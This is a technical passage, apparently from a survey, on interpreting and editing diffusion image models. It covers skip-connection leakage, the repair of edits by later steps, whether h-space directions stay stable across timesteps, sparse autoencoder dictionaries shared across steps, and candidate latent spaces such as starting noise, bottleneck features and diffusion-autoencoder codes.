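An edit inside the network can fail because the original content reaches the output by another route. Tinaz and colleagues call this leakage, and suspect it is why they needed a large strength setting to move objects, even at early steps. In a U-Net, the skip connections are the most likely route.

*Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) shows how much skip connections can carry in Stable Diffusion by replacing some of the features from one picture's run with those from another. Replacing the bottleneck features, or the skip features closest to them, had a limited effect. Replacing the next group of skip features gave a picture of a zebra the silhouette of an elephant and the elephant's savannah background, but kept the zebra's stripes and the picture's original colour scheme.

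Leakage can also create a false timing effect. As the noise falls, the layout becomes clearer in the noisy image, and so probably in the skip features. The skip features then counteract a bottleneck edit of fixed size more strongly at each step, and the edit could stop working before the layout is settled. One way to check is to edit the skip features in the same window. If that moves the object when the bottleneck edit cannot, the layout could still change.

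The prediction without the prompt is another possible route, although guidance amplifies an edit made only to the prediction with the prompt. To test this route, researchers can edit both predictions and multiply the edit's strength by the guidance scale, which gives the same total shift as editing only the prediction with the prompt. If the edit then works much better, the unedited prediction was partly why it had worked poorly. Researchers can also set the guidance scale to 1, which removes the prediction without the prompt.

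Diffusion transformers may reduce the skip-connection problem, which Tinaz and colleagues expect them to solve, but editing only one block's update still leaves the content from earlier blocks in place. SHIFT therefore edits the full tokens.

### Later steps that repair the edit

An edit can also change the network's output and then fade, as the Gaussian solution predicts for most changes to the noisy image. Random samplers can weaken the edit further. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) explains that the noise they add and remove at each step helps to correct earlier mistakes. This correction can also undo a deliberate edit.

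Lee and colleagues made a small edit at the first step and measured the size of the resulting change at the end of the run. The change grew to 1.38 times its initial size in a four-step run of SDXL-Turbo but shrank to 0.30 times its initial size in a 50-step run of the original SDXL. Some of this gap probably comes from the noise level. After one step, the four-step run is already at a noise level of 4.1, while the 50-step run is still above 9, where the sampler shrinks changes more.

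They also ran SDXL-Turbo with more steps than usual. The effect of a push at the first step fell from 2.5% with four steps to 1.2% with eight and 0.6% with 16, which they attribute to the model having more chances to revise the picture. But using more steps also shortens the first one, so less of the push reaches the noisy image. If the steps are evenly spaced, 72% of it does with four steps, 50% with eight and 30% with 16. Allowing for this, the effect falls by about 44% between four and 16 steps, instead of 76%.

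Repair can make late edits look better than early ones, because fewer steps follow them. When Lee and colleagues corrected the background at only one of the four steps, the match with the real background was 16.9 decibels for the first step, 18.2 for the second and 18.5 for the third. Their explanation is that every later step without a correction redraws the area. If so, the higher score for the third step doesn't show that the background forms there.

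Saving the predicted clean image after every step helps distinguish leakage from repair. If the edited and unedited predictions barely differ at the edited step, the edit was too weak or the original content bypassed it (leakage). If they differ clearly at first but then converge, later steps undid the edit (repair). In that case, keeping the edit active for more steps should help, and an early edit should last better with a deterministic sampler than with a random one.

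### Questions to ask about a published claim

When a paper claims that a model decides an attribute at a particular step, these questions help to judge it:

1. Does the edit work when applied at every step? If not, its failure in one window is no evidence about timing.
2. Which rule made the strengths equal, and does the order of the windows hold at other strengths?
3. Did every window use the same direction, and did it beat a direction for an unrelated attribute?
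4. What noise levels do the windows cover, and which levels did nobody test?
5. Did the edit add the attribute or remove it?
6. Does the outcome measure detect that attribute, or only the amount of change?
7. How many prompts and seeds were there, and is the difference larger than the variation between them?
8. Did the edit change the prediction at the edited step, and did the change last?
9. Has a different kind of edit succeeded at the same step? In SDXL-Turbo's first step, blocking attention to an object had no measurable effect, but a push of the same size towards the background did.

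## Whether an editing direction keeps its meaning across steps

Comparing early and late windows with the same editing direction is fair only if the direction does the same thing in both. A vector that adds a smile at $t = 900$ might do nothing at $t = 300$, or it might change the hair instead. The late edit would then fail because the vector was wrong for that step, even if a different vector could still change the smile.

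The evidence on whether an editing direction keeps its meaning across steps is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different things. Some add one vector at many steps and look at the final image. Others find the directions that affect the network most at each step and compare them across steps. These tests can give different results without contradicting each other, because a direction could close the eyes at every step but be among the strongest directions at only a few.

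### One vector for the whole window

Asyrp, the method that edits a U-Net's bottleneck features, normally uses a different shift $\Delta h_t$ for each image and step. Kwon and colleagues averaged these shifts over 20 images at each step, then averaged the results over the $T_e$ steps of the editing window:

$$\Delta h_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{T_e}\sum_t \Delta h_t^{\text{mean}}$$

Adding this one vector at every step of the window gave nearly the same edits as the original shifts.

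Replacing the shifts in a window of steps with their average can give the same picture even if the original shifts were different. Suppose a window has two steps, with shifts of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), and using it at both steps adds up to (2, 2), the same total as before. If the network responds to any given vector in the same way at both steps, the finished picture is also the same, although the original shifts were perpendicular. A single averaged vector could therefore work throughout the window because the shifts were similar or because the network's responses were.

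Kwon and colleagues judged the comparison by eye and tested each attribute in only one window. The smile window, for example, ends at $t = 513$, so the result does not cover the second half of the run. The match was closest for attributes common in the training photographs. For unfamiliar ones, such as a Pixar-style face, they kept the step-specific shifts to avoid small unexpected differences, and they ranked the constant vector lowest of three options for quality.

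They suspect that the longer windows for unfamiliar attributes cause these differences, because the distance between $\Delta h_t$ and $\Delta h_{\text{global}}$ grows as the run proceeds. However, that distance depends on both length and direction. A vector twice as long as $\Delta h_{\text{global}}$ and pointing the same way is as far from it as a vector of $\Delta h_{\text{global}}$'s length turned by 60°. The distance could therefore grow just because later shifts have a different length.

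The results for churches also fit this explanation poorly. The windows for turning a church into a Gothic church, a temple or a department store end between $t = 371$ and 349, at noise levels of about 1.8 to 1.6. The constant vector still gave pictures quite similar to those from the step-specific shifts.

### Directions taken from a single step

$\Delta h_{\text{global}}$ blends information from every step in the window. For local edits, such as opening the eyes, Haas and colleagues instead took one of the most influential directions at a single step and added it at every step. Three directions from each of 50 steps would give a user 150 candidate edits.

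The strongest directions differ between steps. The supplement to Haas and colleagues' paper shows the effects of the top three directions from different steps in four sets of example pictures. They call the difference qualitative and do not measure it, so the pictures do not show how quickly the directions change.

Adding a direction at every step also doesn't show which steps produced the effect. A direction could open the eyes during only a third of the run, and the finished picture would look much the same as if it had worked throughout. SHIFT, the method for editing text tokens in FLUX.1, has the same limitation, since it uses directions from the first step throughout the run. It is less surprising for a direction to keep its meaning there, because the same prompt enters the network at every step.

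Haas and colleagues computed principal components separately at each step, then built each edit by joining the components of the same rank from all the steps. If the first component controlled pose at one step and age at another, the joined edit would probably change both. Several of the joined edits changed mainly one attribute, which is some indirect evidence that the order of the components is fairly stable, at least at the steps that matter for those attributes.

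Bottleneck features are much less stable across steps than edits to them. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) describe features recorded directly from a run as noisy and inconsistent across steps, but accept that a trained vector can stay consistent. They report no measurements of either. To avoid the inconsistency, they used a model that predicts the clean image in very few steps and recorded its features only at the first step.

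Adding the same shift to the features at every denoising step could have the same effect each time, even though the features keep changing. Similarly, raising the red value of every pixel makes a picture redder whatever it shows.

### How far the strongest directions turn

Park and colleagues' editing method finds the changes to the noisy image that affect the bottleneck most. Each change has a corresponding direction in the bottleneck, and the top 50 directions span a 50-dimensional space that they call the local tangent space. To see how much these directions change, they calculated this space for different images and steps and measured the angles between the spaces.

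Two planes through the same point have two principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the angle between the directions that remain, each perpendicular to the one already chosen in its plane. Spaces of 50 dimensions have 50 such angles. The geodesic distance combines them:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \theta_k^2}$$

If the two angles are 30° and 40°, the distance is $\sqrt{30^2+40^2} = 50°$. It is also 50° if the angles are 0° and 50°, although the planes then share a direction. With 50 angles, the distance can reach $\sqrt{50}\times 90°$, or about 636°. Two random 50-dimensional spaces in the bottleneck of the face model described earlier would come close to that maximum, because random directions in a space of 32,768 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

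The distance between two steps describes the whole set of directions, so it can be large even if one of them, such as the smile direction, hardly changes.

The spaces at different steps were similar to each other in models trained on faces or flowers, but much less similar in a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object. Park and colleagues compared models with the same noise schedule and resolution, so a difference in schedule cannot explain the result. They conclude that simpler datasets give more consistent directions across steps.

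They also compared the spaces for 15 images at the same step. The spaces were most similar at $T$ and became less similar as the noise fell.

Prompts had the opposite pattern. Park and colleagues calculated the spaces for 50 captions in Stable Diffusion and found that they were far apart until about $0.7T$, then gradually became more alike. Similar captions gave similar spaces, most clearly at early steps. A direction computed with one prompt may therefore fit another prompt poorly early in the run, which is when directions carry over best between images.

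### Why the directions might turn

Under the Gaussian solution, editing directions do not rotate between steps, because the components are the same patterns for every image and at every step. Changing a component shifts the predicted clean image by a factor of $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the component's variance and $\sigma$ is the noise level, so the components with the largest variance always have the most influence.

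The differences in influence do shrink as the noise level falls, though. At a noise level of 10, components with variances of 100 and 25 have strengths of 0.5 and 0.2. At a noise level of 0.1, the strengths are 0.9999 and 0.9996. A list of the strongest directions then depends on tiny differences, so it could change from one step to the next even if every direction keeps its meaning.

This may also explain why images share directions mainly at the start. Trained networks follow the Gaussian solution most closely at high noise, where their response hardly depends on the image. Wang and Vastola's 64-pixel face model stopped following this solution closely at a noise level of about 4.4. If that level rises in proportion to resolution, it would be around 17 for a 256-pixel model. The noise is far above this level at $T$ but well below it at $0.6T$, where it is about 6.

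On ImageNet, directions can also change because each run has to settle on one kind of object. Early on, a direction that leads from dogs to cars can have a large effect. Once the image is clearly going to be a dog, a small push in that direction does almost nothing, and the differences among dogs matter more. In the earlier example with two possible outcomes, −1 and 1, the estimate likewise stops responding to small pushes once the noise is low. Aligned photographs of faces involve fewer such choices. This would explain the difference between Park and colleagues' datasets, but they did not test it.

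The success of $\Delta h_{\text{global}}$ fits this account. Kwon and colleagues stop applying the smile edit while the noise is still fairly high, and most of their models cover a single kind of subject. A constant vector may work only under both conditions. In an ImageNet model, they found that a single orange, several oranges and a cut orange had different positions in h-space, and they had to train the edit on a collection of similar images to find a direction. This result concerns differences between images rather than steps, but it also suggests that directions are less reusable when the data are more varied.

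### Borrowing a direction from another image

Park and colleagues also tested whether a direction found for one image would edit another. They call the procedure parallel transport:

1. Take the editing direction for the first image and find its counterpart in the bottleneck.
2. Project this counterpart onto the second image's tangent space, which keeps only the part that lies in that space.
3. Convert the result back into a change to the second image's $x_t$.

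Park and colleagues judged from example pictures that directions borrowed from another image consistently gave edits with the same meaning at $T$, but unsatisfactory results at $0.6T$. Their measurements agree with this, since the projected direction turned further from the original when the two images' tangent spaces were further apart. That partly follows from the geometry, because projecting a direction that lies at 60° to the second image's tangent space must turn it by at least 60°.

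The failure at $0.6T$ does not necessarily contradict Kwon and colleagues' smile edits, where the editing window continues to $0.51T$ and a shift optimised for one face adds a smile to others. Their shift acts at hundreds of steps, including those near $T$, while Park and colleagues edit $x_t$ only once. Kwon and colleagues also add their vector unchanged, while Park and colleagues project theirs onto the second image's 50 strongest directions. If a smile direction is not among those 50, the projection discards most of it, even if adding it unchanged would have worked.

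Someone who wants to edit many photographs can probably reuse a trained bottleneck shift, but directions computed from one noisy image are safer to reuse near $T$ than at later steps. The same caution seems to apply to transformers, since in Naouali's tests directions from other runs lost most of their advantage over random noise at step 40 of about 50.

### One dictionary for many steps

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to follow a direction across denoising steps. Each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed number and a fixed output vector, so if one dictionary covers every step, researchers can check at which steps a given feature is active and what it does at each one.

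Separate dictionaries for each step, like those of Tinaz and colleagues, do not allow this. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, also trained a separate dictionary for each step, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and photographs with noise added.

Kim and colleagues measured how well individual features matched the photographs' class labels. For each feature, they calculated the spread of class numbers among the ten photographs that activated it most, so a smaller spread means a purer feature.

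| Photographs | Layer | Score at $t = 25$ | Score at $t = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | In the expanding half | 8.59 | 8.94 |
| 101 kinds of object | Bottleneck | 9.35 | 8.17 |

The features were purest at $t = 25$ for breeds and at $t = 200$ for the more varied objects. Classifiers trained on one layer for both collections showed a similar pattern. The step with the most useful features therefore depends on what someone wants to distinguish. The score is crude because class numbers are arbitrary, yet a feature that responds to classes 3 and 4 scores better than one that responds to classes 3 and 90.

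Later designs use one dictionary for all denoising steps. Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja built SAeUron (2025) to remove unwanted concepts from generated images. According to *SharedSAE*, it pools one block's activations from all steps and does not receive the timestep. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) does supply the timestep, and *SharedSAE* also adds a correction for the network block.

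| Dictionary | What one dictionary covers | How it uses the timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | One block at one step | Separate dictionary for each step |
| Kim and colleagues | One layer at one step | Separate dictionary for each step |
| SAeUron | One block at all steps | Not at all |
| Huang and colleagues | One transformer layer at all steps | Rescales and shifts every channel |
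| *SharedSAE* | Four U-Net blocks at all steps | Adds an offset to every feature's score |

Training one dictionary on activations pooled from all steps does not guarantee that each feature keeps its meaning across steps. A dictionary with 10,000 entries could use 5,000 for early steps and the other 5,000 for late ones. It would reconstruct both sets of activations well, but "cat" would be a different entry, with a different vector, in each half of the run. Good reconstruction therefore shows only that the dictionary is large enough to cover the whole run. Researchers also have to check when each feature is active to establish that the run uses the same features throughout.

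### What a timestep correction changes

The TIDE correction changes an activation $x$ before the dictionary encodes it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

The scale and shift both depend on the timestep and vary by channel, so they can change the direction a feature responds to. For example, a feature that weights two channels equally responds to the direction (1, 1). If the correction doubles the first channel and halves the second, the feature responds to (2, 0.5) in the original activations, which is 31° away from (1, 1), even though the feature keeps the same number.

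The gain from this correction was modest. Huang and colleagues tested dictionaries on 28 layers of the transformer PixArt-α. When they trained on a random sample of the tokens, the correction reduced the error on new data from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations rose only from 0.962 to 0.964, so a dictionary without the timestep captured the direction of the activations almost as well.

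Some of the constancy in TIDE comes from its training. The loss includes a penalty on the difference between features at neighbouring steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}} = \lambda_{\text{temporal}}\,\|F_t - F_{t+1}\|^2$$

Smooth features are therefore partly a result of the method. Huang and colleagues still saw abrupt changes in the feature activations around the step where contours appear. These changes are better evidence of a real change in the network, because the penalty discourages them. To edit pictures, they also use a separate vector between the current and target features at each step.

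SharedSAE corrects for the timestep differently. For the rescaled update $x$ from block $b$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$u_j = e_j\cdot A_b(x) + c_j + \phi_j(t) + \phi_j(b,t)$$

where $e_j$ is the direction the feature looks for, $A_b$ is a small correction for the block and $c_j$ is a constant. The dictionary keeps the 20 highest positive scores out of 10,240. The two $\phi$ terms depend on the timestep, but they only make a feature easier or harder to activate. Within a block, the feature looks for the same direction at every step, and its output vector is the same at every step in all four blocks.

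This design tests constancy over time more strictly than TIDE does, because the timestep cannot change a feature's direction. It is less strict about the network's blocks, because $A_b$ can change the direction that a feature responds to. Training also includes a penalty that pulls the other blocks' average feature activations towards those of the bottleneck.

Retraining the dictionary without the block correction reduced its effective rank, the number of independent directions it contains, from 433 to 187. Retraining it without the timestep correction had a small effect on the main measure. For that measure, the researchers picked the ten features most closely linked to a concept, shifted the range of steps used to pick them, and compared the two lists. The overlap was 0.735 with the correction and 0.720 without it, where 1 means identical lists. Both figures correspond to about eight or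 nine shared features out of ten.

Changing the random seed, which sets the starting noise, altered the lists more than shifting the range of steps did. The overlap between seeds was 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten. However, if the original and shifted ranges have some steps in common, part of the overlap between their lists is automatic.

### Does one dictionary fit better than several?

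SharedSAE also reports a lower reconstruction error than an earlier set of dictionaries, one for each block. Reconstruction error here is the fraction of the activations' variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained.

| Network block | SharedSAE | Separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking half | 0.403 | 0.557 |
| Bottleneck | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| Expanding half, first block | 0.364 | 0.458 |
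| Expanding half, second block | 0.379 | 0.420 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.492 |

The shared dictionary scores better on reconstruction than the separate dictionaries in every block, with 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million, but the scores come from different activations, and one set may be easier to reconstruct. SharedSAE covers 50-step runs of SDXL 1.0. The separate dictionaries come from work on SDXL-Turbo, and the test used them in their original setting of one denoising step without guidance.

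Combining many steps can also lower the score, which is the fraction of variance left unexplained. Suppose the variance within each step is 1, differences between the steps' average activations add another 1, and the dictionary leaves an error of 0.6. The unexplained fraction is then 0.6 within one step but only 0.3 over all steps together. If the researchers calculated the variance over the whole run, this lowered their score but not that of a one-step baseline.

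The comparison shows that one dictionary can explain about 60% of the variance over a whole run, but not that a shared dictionary is better than separate ones for the same model. To measure any loss from sharing, researchers would have to train a separate dictionary for each step on the same SDXL activations, with the same number of active features, and test both kinds at each step.

### Features that move during a run

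With one dictionary for all steps, we can see which features represent a concept at each step. SharedSAE compared the top five features for a concept at the first step with those at later steps, over 340 cases. In the block in the shrinking half, the average overlap fell from 0.746 early in the run to 0.485 at the end, and it also fell in the other three blocks. So the features most closely linked to a concept change substantially across steps, even though the dictionary's output vectors are fixed.

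This is compatible with the stable lists in the earlier test. Those lists were based on averages over a range of steps, which hide changes within the range. They also had ten features instead of five, so a feature could drop from third to eighth place and stay on the list.

The activity linked to a concept also shifts between parts of the network during denoising. Early in the run, the block in the shrinking half has the largest share for most concepts. Its share then generally falls, while those of the bottleneck and the second block in the expanding half rise. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, the researchers found leading features in the shrinking half that faded as others in the expanding half grew stronger.

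An editing vector can therefore lose its effect while keeping its meaning. If a horse edit changes only the block in the shrinking half, its effect may weaken as the horse features in the expanding half come to have more influence on the output. Editing all four blocks would help show whether this has happened or the direction no longer means "horse".

*SharedSAE* points out that a feature has the same output vector everywhere, but its effect on the picture depends on later layers, the current image, the prompt and the noise level. Adding the same vector from a shared dictionary at every step may therefore not have the same effect each time.

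Concept removal provides the best evidence that the shared features are useful throughout a run. For each block, the researchers chose ten features linked to nudity and subtracted their contributions at every step, with weights that varied over the run. A detector found nudity in 139 pictures before the edit and exposed skin in only one afterwards, which showed a bare foot. For objects such as horses, the dictionary without the timestep correction removed the target more strongly but could leave a visible artefact. Because the researchers applied the change at every step, as with the face edits, the results do not show which steps were responsible.

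### Finding a shared space or building one

The constancy a dictionary shows across steps can be real even if the dictionary needs a timestep correction. Activations can grow or shrink during a run while their directions stay the same, and correcting for size only makes them easier to compare. A correction that rotates each feature's direction is more concerning because, with enough freedom, it could assign the same feature number to two unrelated directions, one early in the run and one late.

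By this standard, SharedSAE provides better evidence than TIDE that the denoising steps share a space, because SharedSAE's timestep terms cannot rotate a direction and removing them changes little. Its evidence that blocks share a space is weaker, because it depends heavily on the block correction and on a penalty that encourages similarity. The changing lists of top features also suggest that what the steps share is a set of features, and that the network uses different ones at different steps.

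A direct test would add one feature's vector at a single step, then repeat this at every other step with the same prompt and starting noise. For each step, the vector would be added at more than one strength, and a classifier would measure the intended attribute and several others. If the vector kept its meaning, the intended attribute would change the most wherever the vector had a clear effect, even if the size of the effect varied. If it changed age at one step and hair at another, the same dictionary entry would have different meanings at different steps. Running the test on both a face model and an ImageNet model would also show whether a vector keeps its meaning only on simple data.

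## Whether any one variable is the model's latent space

People who speak of a diffusion model's latent space usually want something like a GAN's code vector, which fixes the whole picture and has directions that work on any face. The phrase could require four things of a variable:

1. Completeness: its value fixes the finished image.
2. Readability: some directions in it match attributes that people can name.
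3. Constancy: a direction means the same thing for every image and at every step.
4. Control: changing the variable produces the expected change in the picture.

A probe can locate an object at steps where an edit no longer moves it, so a variable can be readable at a step without giving control over the image. Researchers have not yet found a variable in an ordinary diffusion model that clearly meets all four requirements.

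### The starting noise

Under DDIM, $x_T$ fully determines the image, although in a text-to-image model the prompt and guidance scale must also stay the same. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) adds that, with enough data, a large enough network and accurate training, the training images alone determine the single $x_T$ that corresponds to a given photograph.

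A GAN's codes are not unique because they usually come from a Gaussian that is the same in every direction. Rotating all the codes and adjusting the generator to match would give an equally good GAN. A diffusion model's codes cannot be rotated like this because its noising process has no trainable parts. That process and the training images determine how probable every noisy image is at every noise level, and the deterministic path depends only on those probabilities. A U-Net and a transformer that had both learned these probabilities perfectly would map the same photograph to the same $x_T$.

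Even if each image has a unique $x_T$, the image's layout can be hard to read from it. In the Gaussian solution, the sampler keeps each component at the same number of standard deviations from average, and in $x_T$ every component has a standard deviation of about 1. A layout component with a value of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1.5 in $x_T$, as does a texture component with a value of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The few components that describe the layout are therefore no larger in $x_T$ than the many thousands that describe texture.

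Haas and colleagues write that blending two starting noises ($x_T$) gives images that vary smoothly from one picture to the other. But Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, got abrupt transitions when they tried this with photographs of faces. The images in between shared the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. There is an averaged smile direction in $x_T$, though finding it took over 200 labelled examples.

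Retraining the network cannot make $x_T$ more readable if the code is unique, but changing the noising process can. In *Diffusion Models with Grouped Latents for Interpretable Latent Space*, Lee, Lee and colleagues divide the entries of the latent into groups and give each group its own noise schedule. When they grouped spatial frequencies instead of pixels, the groups in $x_T$ controlled different levels of abstraction. This requires a specially trained model, so it does not make the $x_T$ of existing models more readable.

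### The noise added at each step

With a random sampler, $x_T$ does not fully determine the finished picture. On the linear schedule, it accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in the picture's coarse component from the earlier examples ($\lambda = 100$). The noise that the sampler adds later determines nearly all the rest.

The full code for such a run is $x_T$ plus the noise from every later step. *Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance* (2022) treats this as one long Gaussian code, which makes the image a deterministic function of the code, as in a GAN. In *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023) point out that infinitely many codes give the same image, because the code consists of $T+1$ arrays, each as large as the image.

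They also found that the noise from an ordinary run is poorly suited to editing. Changing the prompt while keeping the same noise changed the picture's structure. Shifting all the noise arrays sideways by a few pixels destroyed the structure rather than shifting the picture.

Since many codes fit the same picture, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues looked for one that is easier to edit:

1. Make a noisy copy of the photograph for every step, drawing new, independent noise each time.
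2. At each step, work out which noise would take the sampler from the copy at step $t$ to the copy at step $t-1$.

With $\hat\mu_t(x_t)$ for the sampler's next image before it adds noise, and $s_t$ for the standard deviation of the added noise, the second step is

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t(x_t)}{s_t}$$

Neighbouring copies have unrelated noise, so they are further apart than neighbouring images in a normal run, and $z_t$ has to be larger to connect them. Halfway through a 100-step run on the linear schedule, it would be about four times its usual size if the network predicted the noise perfectly. Successive arrays are also negatively correlated, because the noise in each copy is added in one array and subtracted in the next.

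These arrays reproduce the photograph almost exactly. Shifting them by up to 16 pixels shifts a 256-pixel picture with only minor damage, and keeping them while changing the prompt preserves the structure. To recolour a region, the method adds a multiple of the difference between the desired colour and $P_t$ to the arrays over a chosen range of steps.

The code is therefore complete and gives useful control over position and colour. But these edits are operations on the image grid, and the method does not find a direction for smiling or age. The arrays also look nothing like the independent noise the sampler normally draws, so random sampling will almost never produce such a code, and its use is in describing an existing picture for editing.

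### The bottleneck features

The best evidence that bottleneck features don't fully determine the image comes from Haas and colleagues, who swapped these features between the runs generating two faces. The faces exchanged gender but kept their own backgrounds. If the features fully determined the image, each run would have produced the other face.

Haas and colleagues conclude that these features are not a complete latent representation. According to their supplement, the starting noise and the shift $\Delta h$ that the user adds to the features determine the image under DDIM. The list omits the features themselves because the network computes them from $x_t$. In an unedited run, they contain nothing that was not already in the noisy image. H-space is therefore a good place to control the image, but its features do not work as a code for the image. Most possible sets of bottleneck maps would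 not occur in any unedited run.

Calling h-space one space is also partly a matter of definition. Haas and colleagues define it as the stack of maps from all $T$ steps. For their face model, one point in a 1,000-step h-space has 1,000 × 512 × 8 × 8 numbers, or about 33 million. A direction in this space is a list of 1,000 vectors, which need not resemble one another. Because a single direction covers the whole run, it counts as constant across steps by definition. The noisy images from all steps could be combined into a single space in the same way.

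Kwon and colleagues make the stronger, testable claim that shifts in h-space are roughly consistent across steps as well as across images. The evidence for consistency across steps is mixed, and most of the evidence for either kind of consistency comes from models trained on a single kind of subject.

### What one bottleneck map contains at different steps

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*, turned bottleneck maps back into pictures, which shows how the maps' content changes. They wanted to remove haze from photographs. They added noise to clear photographs, ran a frozen ImageNet model on them and recorded $h_t$. For each step, they trained a separate decoder to recover the clear photograph from $h_t$. Then they gave the decoders maps from hazy photographs, which they had not used in the training.

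At small $t$, the decoded pictures showed mainly the content of the scene and looked much like those from the matching clear photographs. As $t$ rose towards 500, they increasingly showed the haze. In a two-dimensional plot of the maps, hazy and clear versions of the same scene lay close together at small $t$. Around $t = 500$, the hazy photographs formed one cluster and the clear ones another. Near $T$, the plot showed no regular pattern.

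This fits the Gaussian account. Haze lightens large areas of an image, so at $t = 500$ it is still visible through noise that hides the edges of a chair.

Yang and colleagues' dehazing network worked best with its content map from $t = 0$ and its haze map from $t = 500$. Taking the haze map from $t = 100$ or $t = 600$ instead made the results about 2 decibels worse. The drop between 500 and 600 is surprisingly large for a change they describe as gradual, so some of it may come from chance differences between training runs.

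A decoder can also miss information that a map contains, and decoding a property does not show that editing the map would change that property. Still, the maps from $t = 0$ and $t = 500$ were useful for different things, which counts against treating the map from a single step as the latent code.

### Models trained with an added code

Researchers can also build a latent space into the model. The diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues comes closest to meeting all four requirements. It has an encoder that compresses a photograph into a code $z_{\text{sem}}$ of 512 numbers, and a DDIM decoder that receives this code at every step. Inside the decoder's U-Net, the code rescales the channels of the feature maps $h$:

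$$\text{AdaGN}(h,t,z_{\text{sem}}) = z_s\,\big(t_s\,\text{GroupNorm}(h)+t_b\big)$$

GroupNorm normalizes the features, and $t_s$ and $t_b$ depend on the timestep. Because $z_s$ is computed from the code alone, the code sets the same channel multipliers at every step, so editing does not require a separate direction for each step.

Preechakul and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on the ordinary noise-prediction task. Denoising is easier with a summary of the clean image, so the encoder learns to put the most helpful information into its code. The code has only 512 numbers and cannot hold everything, so $x_T$ must supply the rest. They find $x_T$ by running DDIM inversion on the photograph with the code as an extra input.

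Keeping the code and drawing a new $x_T$ changed only details such as strands of hair and skin texture, whereas a new code gave a different person. The weights of linear classifiers trained for attributes such as smiling served as editing directions. Moving the code along them changed the attribute while keeping most other details of the photograph.

With the code as an input, the predicted clean image also resembles the final picture much earlier in the run, because the code has already determined much of what the early steps otherwise would.

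Lu, Wu and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation*, found that the single code leaves out background and fine detail and mixes attributes together. Their version takes five codes of 512 numbers each from different levels of the encoder and feeds each code to the matching level of the decoder. Users can combine the coarse codes of one photograph with the fine codes of another. In an ordinary model, coarse and fine properties form mainly at different steps, but here they also have separate codes.

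Both papers tested how well their models rebuild 30,000 photographs of faces at 128 × 128 pixels with 100 denoising steps:

| What the sampler receives | Numbers | LPIPS difference from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| $x_T$ from ordinary DDIM inversion | 49,152 | 0.063 |
| One code and a random $x_T$ | 512 | 0.073 |
| One code and the matching $x_T$ | 49,664 | 0.011 |
| Five codes and a random $x_T$ | 2,560 | 0.038 |
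| Five codes and the matching $x_T$ | 51,712 | 0.009 |

By this measure, a reconstruction from 512 numbers and random noise is nearly as close to the photograph as one from ordinary inversion, which uses 49,152 numbers. Its squared pixel error is over three times as large, though, so the code preserves the general look better than exact pixel values. Size alone does not explain why the five codes do better than the single code. Lu and colleagues tested a single code of 2,560 numbers, and it rebuilt photographs less well than the hierarchical version.

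These results show that a compact code is compatible with diffusion, at least for faces, but not that ordinary diffusion models contain such a code. The decoder can use $z_{\text{sem}}$ because it learned to do so with the encoder from the start. An ordinary model has no input for the code, and its training does not reward it for collecting the meaning of a picture in 512 numbers. Kwon and colleagues note that the method requires training from scratch and cannot be used with existing models.

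The code also cannot generate new pictures on its own, because something has to supply its value. Preechakul and colleagues trained a second diffusion model to produce codes, and that model has its own starting noise.

### Measuring distance in the noise space

Some researchers look for structure in the noisy images by defining distances between them. They want to find the shortest path between two pictures, which should pass through realistic pictures. In a GAN, researchers commonly measure a path through the code space by how much the picture changes along it.

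Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, prove that if $x_T$ is treated as the latent space and path length is measured in pixel space, the shortest path between two pictures is always a cross-fade, where one picture fades out while the other fades in. Under a deterministic sampler, every possible array of pixels has its own $x_T$, including every frame of a cross-fade. A cross-fade is a straight line in pixel space, so no path is shorter, however unrealistic its frames look. A GAN avoids this problem because its latent code is much smaller than the picture, and most cross-fades are not among its possible outputs.

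The result depends on measuring the change in pixels. Park and colleagues instead measure it in the bottleneck features (h-space), where they assume ordinary distances are meaningful. Their geometry for $x_t$ therefore relies on the favourable properties of h-space that Kwon and colleagues reported.

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, define the length of a small move in $x_t$ by how much it changes the score, the rescaled noise prediction, at one fixed step. A small move $v$ has length $\|Jv\|$, where $J$ is the matrix that records how the score responds to small changes in $x_t$. Moves towards other realistic pictures change the score little, so they are shorter than moves away from realistic pictures. In their tests on images and video frames, the shortest paths gave more natural transitions than earlier methods.

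*Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) defines distance between Stable Diffusion's compressed images in terms of probability. Saito and Matsubara object that paths that favour probable images tend to pass through over-smoothed ones.

The Gaussian solution shows how much the score-based distance depends on the chosen step. A move along a component has a length proportional to $1/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. For the fine and coarse components from the earlier examples, the lengths compare as follows:

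| Noise level | Length of a fine move relative to an equal coarse move |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 |

Under this geometry, a change of texture barely differs from a change of layout at high noise, but the two differ greatly at low noise. Which pictures count as close can therefore depend on the denoising step, even with the same model and the same definition of distance.

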